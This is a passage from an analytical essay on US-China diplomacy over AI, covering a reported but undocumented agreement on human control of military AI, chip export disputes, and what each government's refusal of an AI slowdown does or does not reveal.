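Only the American side has reported an agreement on military AI, and it did so in a television interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the White House had not released its own summary a day after the meeting. When Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing. The understanding Bessent described covers far more decisions and is much less well documented.

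Bessent may still be right about what the presidents said. His account is consistent with China's stated policy, which accepts highly autonomous weapons as long as a person can stop them, so the agreement might change very little. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at the start. If approval at the start is enough, a swarm of drones could choose its own targets for hours and a human would still have been "involved". Bessent's two phrases also differ, since "any military decisions" covers much more than "major military actions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

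The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), only the reporter and an outside expert mention the new chip rule. Beijing evidently kept its complaint about chips out of the leaders' meeting, though it had raised it in Geneva. Trump was less careful to avoid friction, and in a speech at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it".

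American officials have also begun to answer the charge of containment directly. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and did not seek to overthrow its government. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he nevertheless insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. Colby was talking about military strategy, so his assurance doesn't address the Chinese complaint, which is mostly about chips, and the Commerce Department handles those.

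### What a refusal before talks can reveal

Trump has explicitly refused a slowdown several times, but no Chinese official has done so in public. American speakers attribute a refusal to China on the basis of a prediction, some newspaper editorials and Trump's own post. The prediction could easily be correct, but even an outright Chinese refusal in September would have been hard to interpret.

China's refusals so far don't show whether it would slow down if the United States did too. A government that wants both countries to slow down, but would rather race than slow down alone, will reject any proposal that binds only itself or that it can't verify. A government that wants to race regardless will reject the same proposal, probably in the same words. The two would respond differently only to an offer in which the rival also slows down and each side can check on the other. Washington has never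 made China that offer. Amodei's offer came from a company and included tighter chip controls, and the US president rejected it the next day.

China also has a bargaining reason not to announce in advance that it would accept a limit on the pace of AI development. It wants the chip controls lifted, and its negotiators are in a stronger position if the Americans have to ask for the limit. Likewise, an American president who called a slowdown urgent would find it harder to demand concessions for joining one.

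A refusal does reveal something about the speaker's position at home. Trump has told voters that slowing down means losing, so agreeing to it would hurt him politically. Guo's vaguer answers left Xi free to agree or refuse. But a government's refusal of one kind of limit doesn't reliably predict its response to another. China declined to endorse the Seoul text on military AI in September 2024 and accepted its main point about nuclear weapons two months later. Trump ruled out limits on AI development on the morning of the September summit, and within two months his treasury secretary announced a limit on its military use.

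Actions the governments take at home are harder to fake. Triolo's first condition for the warning channel is that each government require its AI companies to report serious incidents to it. Each side would lose some secrecy and some goodwill from its industry. A government that imposed this requirement and staffed an office to pass the reports on would show more willingness to accept restraint than either president's remarks have so far.
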